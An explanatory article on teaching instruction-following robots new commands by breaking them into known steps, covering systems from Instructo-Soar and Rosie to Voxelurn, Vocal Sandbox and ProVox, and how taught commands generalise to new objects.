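# Teaching deployed robots new commands by breaking them into known steps, and keeping the taught behaviour reliable

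## Why a robot in use needs to be taught by its user

An instruction-following robot carries out spoken or typed commands in ordinary language. When its user says "bring me a towel", the robot's software works out the movements, so nobody has to write a program for that specific task. The user is whoever gives the robot commands in daily life, such as a householder or a nurse, and is usually not a robotics expert. The robot arrives able to carry out a limited set of commands, and sooner or later the user asks for something outside that set. One remedy is to let the user explain the new command as a series of steps the robot can already perform, which the robot then stores for next time.

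### The layers of an instruction-following robot

Engineers usually build these robots in layers. The top layer interprets the user's sentence, often together with a camera image, and selects the robot's next action. In older systems this layer is a semantic parser, which turns a sentence into a formal instruction such as "PICKUP Mug". In newer ones it is a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on text and pictures. The middle layer is a set of skills, such as grasping an object, opening a drawer or moving to another room. The lowest layer consists of controllers. A skill might output a target position for the hand, which the controllers turn into motor movements while keeping a walking robot upright.

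*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered arrangement now common in humanoid robots, in which engineers number the layers from the bottom. System 0 is the controller that coordinates the whole body. System 1 is a policy, meaning a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. System 2 is the vision-language model that interprets the scene and the request. The paper's own robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, has no System 1 policy. Instead, OpenAI's GPT Astra directly calls named skills from a library: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and pick from a drawer. After exploring and mapping an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view when the request came. Each skill returns its outcome to Astra, which can revise the next decision if a grasp fails.

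Where a lesson can be stored depends on how the robot's layers fit together. In a skill library, a new command can be stored as a name for a sequence of existing skills. A single network that turns camera images into movement has no such list, so the lesson has to go in the language layer above it or change the network itself. In both cases, a lesson given in words mostly rearranges what the lower layers can already do, so it won't add a scrubbing motion of the wrist that no skill contains.

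### What a fixed system does with "wash the coffee mug"

*Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020) describes the usual practice as static "train-then-deploy". Developers collect a large set of commands paired with the right actions, train a model on the pairs, and deploy it, hoping it will handle sentences that were not in the training data. After that, the model does not change, whatever the user says to it.

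Suppose a household robot of this kind can go to an object, pick it up, put it somewhere, open and close things, and turn things on and off. When its user says "wash the coffee mug", the robot can already make nearly every movement the chore needs, but it has no link between the word "wash" and a particular sequence of those movements.

If the software can detect that the command lies outside its training, it reports that it cannot interpret the command, and the user has to try other wording or dictate the chore one step at a time. Dictation works, but a fixed system does not store the steps, so the user has to repeat them for the next dirty mug. Without such detection, the software guesses. In one example, Karamcheti and colleagues gave the mug command to a conventional neural network that they had trained only on basic commands, and it returned an instruction to open the mug, which their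 simulated robot could not execute. That failure was harmless, but a wrong guess that the robot can execute is worse, and might break the mug.

In teaching by decomposition, the user dictates the same steps, explaining that washing the coffee mug means going to the mug and picking it up, going to the sink and putting the mug inside, and turning on the faucet. The system stores this list of known steps, called the decomposition, under the new command. From then on, "wash the coffee mug" works as a single instruction. Ideally, "wash the tomato" works too, though nobody has taught it.

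Astra can turn "tidy up the kitchen" into a sequence of actions without a lesson from anyone, and a similar model can presumably produce a reasonable plan for washing a mug. The case for user teaching therefore rests less on vocabulary than it did in 2020. But no training set contains the fact that a particular household soaks its mugs first, or that the hand-painted one must never go in the dishwasher, so somebody who lives there has to tell the robot. In Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024), Stanford roboticist Jennifer Grannen argues more broadly that some situation outside the training data will always defeat a fully autonomous robot, and that the people in the home know what it should be doing. "Always" may be too strong for a field moving this fast, but even a robot that can do every chore still needs to find out how its owner wants them done.

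### Other ways to teach a robot

Ordinary programming is the oldest alternative and the most expressive, since a program can contain loops, exceptions and exact measurements. But it demands a lot of the programmer, as Huffman and Laird explained in 1993 in *Learning procedures from interactive natural language instructions*. Programmers work in an artificial language, away from the situation in which the machine will act, and the machine doesn't ask them questions as they write. They therefore have to know which procedures it already contains, foresee the effects of long sequences, cover every situation in which the procedure will be used, and leave out no step. Someone instructing the robot while standing at the sink can deal with just the mug in front of them, and can add a missing step when the robot stops and asks.

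Demonstration means showing the robot the movement. The user may guide the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, and some systems learn from video of a person doing the chore. This conveys details that are hard to put into words, such as the curve of a wrist or the speed of a pour. Stanford HAI describes an example from Vocal Sandbox, a Stanford system that takes lessons in several forms. A user making a stop-motion film asked the robot to "zoom in" on a Lego figure. The robot asked what zooming meant, and the user moved its camera from one place to another, along a path that would have been difficult to describe.

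Demonstrating a task takes physical effort and sometimes special equipment, and one demonstration is often not enough. A demonstration also leaves out how the teacher thinks about the task, because a system that learns by observation receives one flat sequence of primitives, the built-in steps that are not made of other steps. Verbal instruction can also convey how the steps are grouped. For example, "pick up the mug" may stand for several primitives, and the teacher needs to break it down only if the robot can't already follow it. Huffman and Laird calculated that a task of six primitive actions allows more than 100 different sequences of interactive instruction, depending on what the learner can already do.

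Ratings and rewards require the least expertise from the user, who watches the robot try a task, then scores the attempt or picks the better of two. People can do this even for tasks they couldn't explain or perform, and their scores can convey a standard, such as how clean a mug should be. But a score doesn't show which step went wrong or what the robot should do instead, so learning from scores alone tends to take many attempts. In a kitchen, each attempt takes time and may break a mug.

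Decomposition is more like explaining a job to a new colleague. The user needs no code or special equipment, but does need a fair idea of which steps the robot can already carry out. The user tells the robot which steps to group together, in what order, and what to call the result. The robot can only learn tasks that can be built from steps it already knows. In the mug lesson above, putting the mug in the sink and turning on the faucet only rinses it. If no known step scrubs, no arrangement of known steps will get dried coffee off the bottom, and the user has to demonstrate the scrubbing or wait for the manufacturer to add it.

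### From Soar to vision-language-action policies

People were teaching machines new commands in plain English decades before the current robots existed. In the early 1990s, Huffman and Laird at the University of Michigan built Instructo-Soar using Soar, a general framework for building problem-solving agents. Their agent had primitives for moving to a table, moving its arm, and opening and closing its hand. It had no operation for the command "Pick up the red block", so it created a new, empty one and asked for instructions. The teacher told it to move to the yellow table and then to move its arm above the red block. The hand was too low to move above the block, so the agent asked again, and the teacher said "Move up". The remaining steps were to move down, close the hand and move up again, after which the teacher declared the operation finished.

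After this first run, the agent could repeat only that exact task with that exact block. When it next received the command, it went back over the stored instructions and worked out why each one helped, which let it drop irrelevant details. This required a definition of success, which the agent got by comparing the scene before and after and counting every change as part of the goal, so standing at a table became part of the meaning of "pick up". Huffman and Laird called the rule "clearly too simple". One example rarely shows which of its details matter, and the method has had this problem ever since.

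In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers applied the idea to service robots in real buildings. Many robots of the period could follow spoken directions but did not store them. Rybski and colleagues did teach a service robot whole tasks by voice, but the speaker had to use a strict syntax. *An Interactive Approach for Situated Task Specification through Verbal Instructions* (Meriçli, Klee and colleagues, 2014) relaxed this requirement for CoBot, a wheeled robot that delivered messages and escorted visitors at Carnegie Mellon University. The program searched each typed or spoken instruction for keywords such as "forward", "turn", "until" and "if", ignored words it did not recognise, and asked the user to confirm each step. It then built a graph of actions with conditions and loops, which the user could name, save and later load as part of a larger task.

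Keyword search can handle only limited variety in how people talk. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers focused more on the semantic parser and ran into a trade-off that Karamcheti and colleagues describe. Parsers built on grammars could reliably apply what they learned from a single example, but one that had learned "wash the coffee mug" might fail on "clean the mug". Neural networks handled rewording well, but a single example was hardly enough to train them. In 2020, Karamcheti and colleagues built a system in a simulated household to try to combine reliable learning from one example with the ability to handle rewording.

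Large language models eased that trade-off. From about 2022, researchers used them to translate a user's request into a short program that calls the robot's skills, which made rewording much less of an obstacle. Vocal Sandbox worked this way in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by present standards. Its user could define "pack" as picking up an object, going to the gift bag and letting go, and then use the word as a command.

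Vision-language-action policies are the most recent approach. They learn the whole path from image and instruction to movement, so nobody has to write each skill by hand. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, builds its robots around such a model, Helix. A robot with this kind of policy can do more from the start, but its abilities no longer come as a list that a user could read and build on when teaching it.

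### Robots on sale and on trial in late 2026

Most working robots still have little use for new commands. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and most of them repeat set routines. Even the humanoids in factories have had narrow jobs. Figure's earlier model spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts for welding, and moved more than 90,000 of them in about 1,250 operating hours.

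Companies are selling humanoid robots faster than buyers are putting them to work. Counterpoint Research put worldwide shipments above 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub, with much of the growth in theme parks, shops and public venues. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) includes an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 and only a few thousand were actually working. Agility Robotics, which had the longest commercial record in the industry when it went public in November, took in $174,362 in the first half of the year.

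Home robots are only just arriving, and they will probably be given many commands their makers did not foresee. In September Figure published a test of its robots in 30 homes they had never entered. They finished 56% of trials, against 9% for a version without pretraining on the company's recordings of human behaviour. Salvador notes that the robots had already trained elsewhere on the chores tested, which were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The 56% therefore applies only to chores the robots had trained on, and they would probably do worse on others.

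Tau Robotics has opened a pilot in San Francisco to 1,000 households, which can hire a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, CBS News reported in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Tau trains the robots itself, and technicians monitor them for safety, according to CNN Indonesia's *Robot Ini Bisa Bersih-bersih Rumah, Tarifnya Rp535 Ribu/Jam* (2026). In ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), DYNA Robotics presents its new robot as able to complete whole workflows without human help. The company says its technology is already used in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. Neither company describes a role for customers in training the robots.

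1X has the clearest public arrangement for teaching a home robot new chores. Its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month on a subscription that ships later. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through the task, and the session also helps NEO learn (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The expert is a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The company's operator therefore teaches by demonstration, while the owner chooses the chore and the time and lets a stranger see inside their home. 1X also wants NEO to learn from data it gathers by itself, according to The Robot Report, which would remove people from the process.

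Cheaper robots give their owners more control over what they do. *Matic's Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now* (Davis, 2026) reports that the Matic robot vacuum has accepted compound spoken commands since August, such as a request to vacuum one room's rug and then mop another room's floor. The owner can therefore combine known steps, but teaching a new command by decomposition would also require naming the sequence and having the vacuum store it. Nori, a San Francisco startup, comes closest to advertising this kind of teaching. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes its $1,688 A3 as a humanoid that learns tasks and that users can customise. Nori planned to assemble 100 of them in its second batch this autumn.

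## Breaking a new command into known steps

A decomposition is an ordered list of steps, because a robot can't put a mug in the sink before picking it up. Every step must already have a meaning for that robot. The set of known steps changes as people teach the robot new ones, so a user can explain a chore with the word "wash" only after somebody has taught the robot that word.

Few people want to write such lists from scratch, so researchers have looked for ways to draw them out of ordinary use.

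### Doing the job first and naming it afterwards

Karamcheti and colleagues split each household task into an interaction phase and a teaching phase. During interaction, the user types commands and the simulated robot carries out the ones it can interpret. If it replies that it doesn't understand "wash the coffee mug", the user breaks the chore into simpler commands. The simulation has no reset, so a user who sends the robot to the wrong place has to correct the mistake with more commands.

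Teaching begins once the robot has completed the task. The system shows the user each command it could not interpret, along with the actions that followed, described in plain English ("go to the mug") rather than code. The user then marks the consecutive actions that the command stood for. This is easier than writing a definition, since the user only has to recognise the right actions in a record of what just happened. The robot has also already carried out the whole sequence at least once.

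The robot had six primitives: GOTO, PICKUP, OPEN, CLOSE, TOGGLE, which turns something on or off, and PUT, which places one object in or on another. The researchers linked these to English with 44 example commands. In those terms, the mug lesson produces this program:

```
wash the coffee mug =
    GOTO Mug
    PICKUP Mug
    GOTO Sink
    PUT Mug Sink
    TOGGLE Faucet
    TOGGLE Faucet
```

The two TOGGLEs turn the tap on and then off. The user next had the robot pick the mug up again but left that action out of the definition, so "wash" ends with the mug in the sink. Another person might have included it. Because it was left out, the robot's hand is empty after "wash the tomato", and it presumably can't obey "place the tomato on the table" until someone tells it to pick the tomato up.

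In Vocal Sandbox, the user says the steps aloud instead of marking past actions. *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software turns a spoken lesson about putting snacks in a lunch bag into a small Python function, `pack`, that takes the object as an argument. A language model writes only the function's name and description, and a separate program-induction algorithm builds the body from the user's steps.

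ProVox, which extends Vocal Sandbox, lets the user teach before the robot starts moving. The user types a goal and some test requests, then looks at the plans that the language model produces. If a plan is wrong, the user can build a new function by choosing its steps from a drop-down menu. Grannen and colleagues compare a user who teaches a single "pack" command with a more cautious user who splits the job into two commands. The cautious user's first command stops the hand above the object, so they can check the grasp before the second command finishes the move. Both versions get the snack into the bag, but the two-command version also records where the user wants to stay in control.

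### Lessons inside lessons

A taught command becomes a known step in later lessons. Mohan and Laird used this to teach seven tasks to Rosie, a successor to Instructo-Soar that also runs on Soar (*Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction*, 2014). Rosie controlled a robot arm on a table-top model of a kitchen, with a pantry, a stove and foam blocks for food. "Serve" consisted of "cook" and "place", and "cook" had steps of its own. If the instructor mentioned "cook" before Rosie knew it, Rosie learned "cook" and then returned to "serve". In simulated trials, later lessons took fewer exchanges when Rosie kept what it had learned in earlier ones.

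Users don't have to plan this nesting. In *Back to the Blocks World* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2014), a person asks a robot arm to stack a blue block on a red one. The arm has no action called "stack", so it asks for instructions. The person begins with "grab", which the arm doesn't have either. The software puts "stack" on hold and learns "grab" from three instructions: open the gripper, move to the blue block, close the gripper. When the person says the grab is complete, the "stack" lesson resumes.

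Without that announcement, the software may be unable to tell where one lesson ends and the next begins. *Toward Human-Style Learning in Robots* (Nirenburg and Wood, 2017) describes an instructor teaching a robot to build a chair. The instructor says "First, you will build a front leg", gives six commands for fetching parts and tightening a screw, and then says "You built a back leg", so the front leg must have ended somewhere in those six commands. The program marks all six as disputed until the instructor builds another front leg, this time with three commands and a clear ending. Those three match the start of the disputed run, so the program assigns the rest to the back leg. If it never finds a match, it stores the lesson incomplete.

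Every chain of nested commands has to end in primitives, because only primitives connect to the motors. If a user explains "tidy" as "clean up" and "clean up" as "tidy", the robot never reaches a movement it can make. *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue* (2024) describes a robot that compares the skill it needs with descriptions of the skills in its library. If it finds no match, it asks the user and learns the movement from a few demonstrations. Later spoken lessons can then use that movement as a primitive.

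Systems also differ in whether a newly taught command keeps its references to earlier taught commands. In Karamcheti and colleagues' system, programs consist entirely of primitives. If a user teaches "wash" and then uses it while teaching a longer chore, the chore's program contains six primitives and no reference to "wash". Vocal Sandbox instead stores a call to the earlier function. If someone later changed what "wash" means, only a chore that stored the call would change with it.

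### One step at a time or all at once

She and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a robot arm. People either gave it one step at a time and watched the arm after each, or gave it the whole sequence in one instruction. Five people each taught the arm five actions (pick up, grab, drop, clear the top of a block, and stack) in both ways, for a total of 50 lessons. The teachers judged 45 lessons successful, and all five failures were among the 25 all-at-once lessons.

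In one failure, a woman trying to teach "stack" told the arm to move the blue block to the red block on the left. She expected it to set the block down, open its gripper and move away, but it stopped with the block above the red one. Someone giving one step at a time would have seen this immediately and added the missing steps. Step-by-step lessons took longer in most cases, partly because teachers stopped to fix such problems.

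The researchers then tried each learned action in ten new arrangements of the blocks. Actions taught step by step did better, except for clearing the top of a block. For that action, one teacher had marked a step-by-step lesson as successful although the software had failed to learn it. Seeing the arm perform an action correctly is therefore not enough to show that the software has learned it.

This experiment was small. If the five failures had fallen at random among the 50 lessons, all of them would have landed in the all-at-once half about one time in 40. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, since the lessons came from only five people. The explanation is still plausible, because people leave things out when they describe a job and notice the gaps when they see the result.

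ProVox is a compromise, because its user can check a written plan before the arm moves. The user can spot a missing "release" step in the plan, but can't tell from it that the gripper will slip. People packing lunch bags finished 38.7% faster with ProVox than with Vocal Sandbox. But ProVox also suggests the next action without waiting for an instruction, so teaching in advance may account for only part of the gain.

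### Teaching the steps or teaching the goal

A system can store a new command as a procedure, which is a list of steps. It can instead store a goal, meaning the state of the world that the command should bring about, and work out the steps each time the command is given.

The robot arm used by She and colleagues learns a command as a goal, even though its teachers only give it steps. The software compares the scene before and after the lesson. It keeps the changes to the blocks named in the command, plus the state of the gripper, and discards the steps. "Grab" is stored as "the gripper is closed and the block is inside it", and a planner finds a sequence of moves that achieves this wherever the blocks are. This rule is more selective than Instructo-Soar's, which counted every change in the scene as part of the goal.

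When the instructor tells Rosie to store the red cylinder, Rosie asks what the goal is, and the instructor answers that the cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed. Rosie then searches for actions that would achieve that goal. If it finds none, it asks what to do next, and the instructor tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry. How much Rosie asks depends on how far ahead it can search. With no search, it relied on the instructor for every step, but when Mohan and Laird let it search four actions ahead, it found the whole method without asking for any steps.

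After the lesson, Rosie simulates the instructed actions from its record of the starting scene. It uses built-in models of what each action does to find the facts that made each step useful, and stores the result as rules. One rule is roughly "if the object is in the pantry and the pantry is open, close the pantry". This rule applies however the pantry came to be open, because it depends on the current state rather than on its place in a sequence, as a line in a procedure does.

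This works only if the robot can detect the goal and predict what its actions will do. In *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, Mininger and Laird (2018) changed Rosie so that it could still learn when part of that knowledge was missing. After a lesson, the revised Rosie works backwards from the last step. If it can explain how a step leads to the goal, it learns a flexible rule; otherwise, it stores an instruction to perform that step, as in a procedure.

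To test this, they removed Rosie's knowledge that after picking something up, the robot is holding it, then asked it to deliver a package to David. Rosie knew that the goal was for David to be holding the package, but could not work out how to start. Once the instructor said "Pick up the package", it worked out on its own that it should find David and hand the package over. It stored the pickup as a fixed step and the rest as rules. This seems a sensible default for a home robot, which will often understand only part of a chore.

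### Where each kind of lesson breaks down

The mug program works only if the tap starts off, a condition its teacher probably never noticed. If the tap is already running when someone says "wash the tomato", the first TOGGLE turns the water off and the second turns it back on, so the robot leaves it running. The teacher presumably said whether to turn the tap on or off, but the system has one primitive for both, and its parser strips "on" and "off" from a sentence before interpreting it.

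*A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2013) reports a similar case, in which Rosie skips the step of opening the pantry if it is already open. But washing is harder to state as a goal than storing, because "the mug is clean and the tap is off" is useful only to a robot that can see dirt and has a model in which running water removes it.

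A goal inferred by comparing the scene before and after washing could be worse than the program. The tap is off both times, and to a camera that can't detect coffee stains, the mug looks the same except that it is now in the sink. The robot would learn that "wash" means "put in the sink", and its planner would leave out the water. For this particular fault, separate primitives for turning the tap on and off are a simpler remedy than any goal, because turning on a running tap does nothing.

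Defining a command by its goal works better than recording its actions when the user makes a mistake and repairs it during the lesson. Users of Karamcheti and colleagues' system can't rewind, and they have to mark an unbroken run of actions as the definition. If a user teaching the robot to wash a mug has it put the mug on the counter by accident and then pick it up again, the definition includes both actions, and the robot will visit the counter every time it washes something. Mohan and colleagues consider a lesson in which the instructor has their robot, Rosie, move a blue cylinder to the garbage by way of the pantry. Rosie keeps only the steps of picking the cylinder up and putting it in the garbage, because the detour doesn't help reach the goal.

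The same pruning could remove a step that matters for a reason missing from the robot's models. If a household soaks its mugs before rinsing them, but the robot's models imply that rinsing is enough, the robot would skip the soaking, whereas a robot following the procedure as taught would keep it. Pruning also doesn't help if the instructor states the wrong goal, and Mohan and Laird acknowledge that their method assumes an instructor who makes no errors.

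Some tasks have no end state. A robot that patrols a building may leave everything exactly as it was, so it can't learn the task by comparing the building before and after. Mininger and Laird's blended method handles such tasks by storing the steps to perform in order. They taught Rosie to lead a tour by sending it to the main office and then the copy room, with a sentence to say in each, and it could then repeat the tour without further instruction. Tasks like "Keep the kitchen clean" are harder because the robot must maintain a condition indefinitely, and the 2018 version of Rosie could not learn them.

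It also couldn't learn conditions or loops, although CoBot, the Carnegie Mellon delivery robot, had accepted "if" and "until" in 2014. A record of executed actions can't supply them, because it contains only what the robot did on that occasion. If a fire extinguisher was in its place during the lesson, the record has no step for fetching a new one, so the user has to state the condition.

By 2022 Rosie could learn from such sentences. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger and Laird (2022) taught it to guard a simulated barracks. It learned to inspect rooms, fetch an extinguisher if a sentry post lacked one, and repeat its round until the relieving officer appeared. One instruction was to turn the light switch on if it was off, the kind of sentence the mug lesson needed. The lesson took 17 minutes and involved 224 tasks, counting subtasks.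 Rosie then performed a varied version of the job for 28 minutes, completing 389 tasks without asking a question.

Rosie learned a lot from one lesson, but it was in a simulation where it recognised objects without error, and its instructor knew which conditions to state. Someone teaching "wash" at their own sink, with the tap off, has no particular reason to say what the robot should do if the tap is on.

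## Generalising from one taught example

A user who has taught a robot to wash a coffee mug doesn't want to give another lesson for a tomato. But the lesson involved one mug in one kitchen, and it doesn't show which details the user would be happy to change. The software has to decide which parts of the lesson stay fixed and which become slots that other objects or values can fill. One-shot generalisation, applying a command correctly to new cases after a single example, depends largely on that decision.

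### Turning named objects into slots

The simplest rule relies on the words of the command. If the user named an object in the command, that object becomes a slot wherever it appears in the steps, and everything else stays fixed. Karamcheti and colleagues call the result a "lifted" command. Their software picks out the object name in "wash the coffee mug", which leaves the pattern "wash the \<object\>". A list written in advance links "coffee mug", "mug" and "cup" to a single type, Mug. The software then goes through the six-step program from the lesson and replaces Mug with the slot:

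```
wash the <object> =
    GOTO <object>
    PICKUP <object>
    GOTO Sink
    PUT <object> Sink
    TOGGLE Faucet
    TOGGLE Faucet
```

The command didn't mention the sink or the faucet, so both remain constants. When the user says "wash the tomato", the software gets the same pattern with Tomato as the object, finds the stored program and writes Tomato in all three places. The robot takes the tomato to the sink and rinses it.

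This works because people tend to name the thing that varies and leave out what seems obvious. The result therefore also depends on how the user phrased the command. If the user had taught the robot to "wash the coffee mug in the sink", the sink would have become a slot too. "Wash the tomato in the bathtub" would then work, but "wash the tomato" would supply only one object to a program that needs two.

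Pronouns cause the opposite problem. In one of Karamcheti and colleagues' examples, the user teaches "place it on the counter" as going to the counter and putting the mug there. Unless the software first replaces "it" with "the mug", only the counter becomes a slot. The robot could then use the command to place a mug on any surface, but not to place anything else.

Eli, the robot in *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (2018), got its slot from the steps instead. Its user used a series of spoken steps, including pointing, to teach it to poke things. Because pointing needs a target, poking did too, so Eli could immediately poke other objects in the scene. This method avoids the dependence on phrasing, but it is best suited to commands with a single target. Washing a mug involves going to the mug and the sink, and the steps alone don't show which of those the user will want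 to change.

### Keeping the slots apart

"Place the tomato on the table" names two objects, and its program is GOTO DiningTable; PUT Tomato DiningTable. Karamcheti and colleagues write the lifted version as GOTO \<OBJ\>; PUT \<OBJ\> \<OBJ\>, with the same label in all three places. Read literally, this gives the software three blanks to fill and two objects to fill them with. If it filled them from left to right for "place the mug on the counter", the robot would go to the mug and then try to put the counter somewhere. The software has to remember which blank belongs to which object in the sentence, and numbering them is enough:

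```
place the <1> on the <2> =
    GOTO <2>
    PUT <1> <2>
```

A simulator can catch some mix-ups. Karamcheti and colleagues' software discards any candidate program that their simulation can't execute, such as one that has the robot put down a counter it isn't holding. But suppose a user has taught "stack the bowl on the plate" as fetching the bowl, going to the plate and putting the bowl on it. If the slots are swapped, the robot fetches the plate and puts it on the bowl. Every step succeeds, so checking that the program runs won't catch the mistake.

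Even when a slot is numbered correctly, the robot can choose the wrong object to fill it. In the same system, "table" can mean a dining table, a coffee table or a side table, and the software chooses whichever is physically closest. If a user teaches the command beside the dining table, the robot might put the next tomato on the coffee table if that is closer.

### How Voxelurn chose what could vary

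Besides changing the object, people may ask for three towels instead of two, or for the shelf on the left. Voxelurn, a program that builds structures out of coloured blocks from typed commands, can make slots for numbers, colours, directions and whole actions. Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017), in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, gave it a small core language with commands such as "add red top" and "repeat 3 [add red top]", which users then extended with definitions. Karamcheti and colleagues later based their teaching procedure on Voxelurn's.

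A definition has a head, which is the new command, and a body, which is a series of commands that Voxelurn can already interpret. One user defined "add palm tree" as making a brown trunk of height 3, going to the top of the tree and adding leaves. Each of those steps had its own definition, so "add leaves here" meant selecting all the sides and adding green. Voxelurn prompts the user for a definition when it can't interpret a command, or when the user rejects every interpretation it offers. If a line in the body is ambiguous, the user has to choose a meaning while teaching the command, which keeps the ambiguity out of the new definition. For example, "move forward" could mean moving a block or moving only the selection, which works like a cursor.

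Users write definitions with concrete values and never declare any slots. To find them, Voxelurn looks for matches, which are parts of the head that mean the same thing as some part of the body. Suppose a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The colour, the direction and the number all appear on both sides, and so does the complete action "add red top". Voxelurn can therefore derive two different rules:

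```
add <colour> <direction> times <number> =
    repeat <number> [add <colour> <direction>]

<action> times <number> =
    repeat <number> [<action>]
```

The version with an action slot is more powerful, because it also covers "move left times 4". That makes it tempting to turn the largest match into a slot every time. The definition of "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red" shows why this fails. The largest match is "add red left", and making it a slot gives this rule:

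```
<action> and here = <action>; add red
```

With this rule, "add blue left and here" puts a blue block on the left and a red one here. Wang and colleagues found that choosing "add red", the match that covers most of the body, also generalises wrongly. The correct rule has slots only for the colour and the direction:

```
add <colour> <direction> and here =
    add <colour> <direction>; add <colour>
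```

Since "red" lies inside "add red left", the two matches overlap and can't both become slots. Voxelurn therefore compares sets of matches that don't overlap, considering only sets to which it couldn't add another match without creating an overlap. Wang and colleagues call these maximal packings. If P is such a set and d is a match in it, Voxelurn chooses

```
P* = the P with the largest value of  Σ score(d), summed over every d in P
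```

The scores come from a statistical model that learns as people use the program. For a sentence x typed by user u, the model gives each interpretation d a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(d, x, u)). Here φ lists features of the interpretation, such as which rules it used and who wrote them, and θ contains a weight for each feature. When a user accepts a result, Voxelurn adjusts the weights to make interpretations with that result more probable. A rule that often generalises wrongly should lose weight, and so should the matches that produced it. The same definition might then produce a different rule the next time somebody gives it.

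Voxelurn also derives a more cautious rule from each definition, with slots only for single colours, numbers and directions. This rule is the closest equivalent to lifting named objects, and it gives the right answer for "add red left and here". When a definition only rewords a command, Voxelurn can also learn a synonym. If "move up" is defined as "move top", only one word on each side is unmatched, so the program infers that "up" means "top".

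Wang and colleagues let users define almost anything but not redefine the core language, because without this protection ambiguities spread uncontrollably once "red" could mean many different colours. A household robot probably needs the same protection for its primitives, since every taught chore depends on them.

### One language for 42 builders

Wang and colleagues tested Voxelurn with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, a worker had to copy a given structure exactly, which required learning some of the core language. Seventy people passed, and 42 of them went on to build whatever they liked. They produced 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. The body of a definition contained 6.5 commands on average, and the longest contained 96. From these definitions Voxelurn derived 2,817 rules, compared with fewer than 100 in the core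 language.

Over the three days, the builders came to prefer the language they had taught. It accounted for 72.9% of all the commands whose results they accepted, and 85.9% of the last 10,000.

Those percentages don't measure how often a definition carried over correctly to a new case. Many definitions were abbreviations, such as "l" or ">" for "select left", which have nothing to generalise. The more ambitious ones tended to be whole objects without any slots, such as "dancer". Builders also accepted the results of only 36,589 of the 64,075 commands they tried. Voxelurn found an average of 8.73 interpretations for each command, and the builder could look at the resulting structures and choose one. A wrong generalisation therefore did little harm. A robot washing a mug can't carry out every interpretation and then let its owner choose among the results.

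Some definitions didn't generalise as the builders would have expected. One builder defined "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here", but the numbers in the command didn't match those in the steps defining it. With "black 10x10x10 frame", the software failed to split "10x10x10" into separate numbers. In both cases, the matching procedure couldn't identify which numbers should vary, though a person reading the definition would see this at once.

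All 42 builders taught a single shared language, so each could use what the others had defined. Wang and colleagues encouraged this with bonuses for people whose definitions other builders used. The drawback is that one person's private shorthand can affect how everyone else's sentences are interpreted. One person had defined many commands that were just a single short word or symbol. The feature for that author received the most negative weight of all, so Voxelurn ranked interpretations based on that person's rules lower.

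The model also had a weight for each pairing of an author with a user. Some of these weights became strongly positive and others strongly negative, so two people could type the same words and see different interpretations ranked first. Members of a household would need something similar. In Grannen and colleagues' study of ProVox, five participants taught a command called "pack" and gave it three different programs between them. Karamcheti and colleagues avoided such conflicts by giving each user a separate parser, but each member of a family would then have to teach the robot the same tasks, such as washing a mug.

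### Functions written with a language model

In programming terms, a lifted command is a function and its slots are the arguments. Vocal Sandbox and its extension ProVox store commands this way. Grannen and colleagues describe a lesson in ProVox as a pair, the command that failed and the program that the user's steps produced. In their example, the command is "Pack the Rice Krispies in the lunchbox", and the program is pickup(RICE_KRISPIES); goto(LUNCH_BAG); release().

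Besides the name and description that the language model writes, the function needs a body and a type signature, which lists the arguments and the kind of thing that each one accepts. Both come from a unification procedure, of the kind that Voxelurn and Karamcheti and colleagues' system used. Unification compares two expressions and works out which substitutions would make them agree. Here the Rice Krispies in the program correspond to the item named in the command, so the procedure replaces them with a variable:

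```
pack(obj: ObjectRef) =
    pickup(obj)
    goto(LUNCH_BAG)
    release()
```

The software adds the function to the robot's list straight away, so the robot can use it for the next request to pack something. The description helps the language model match the function to suitable requests.

The simple lifting rule would have made the lunchbox a slot, since the user named it too, but it stayed a constant. This is convenient because the user can say "pack the Skittles" without mentioning the lunchbox, but the function can't handle "pack the Skittles in the suitcase".

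*Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024), the original description of the system, gives the language model more influence over this choice. The model also writes the type signature, leaving only the body to a procedure that replaces the named object with a variable. The prompt on the paper's early project page has the model list the command's arguments. A language model with a sense of what people usually vary probably chooses better than a rule that counts every object mentioned. But a user can learn the simple rule and phrase lessons accordingly, which is harder to do with a model's judgement.

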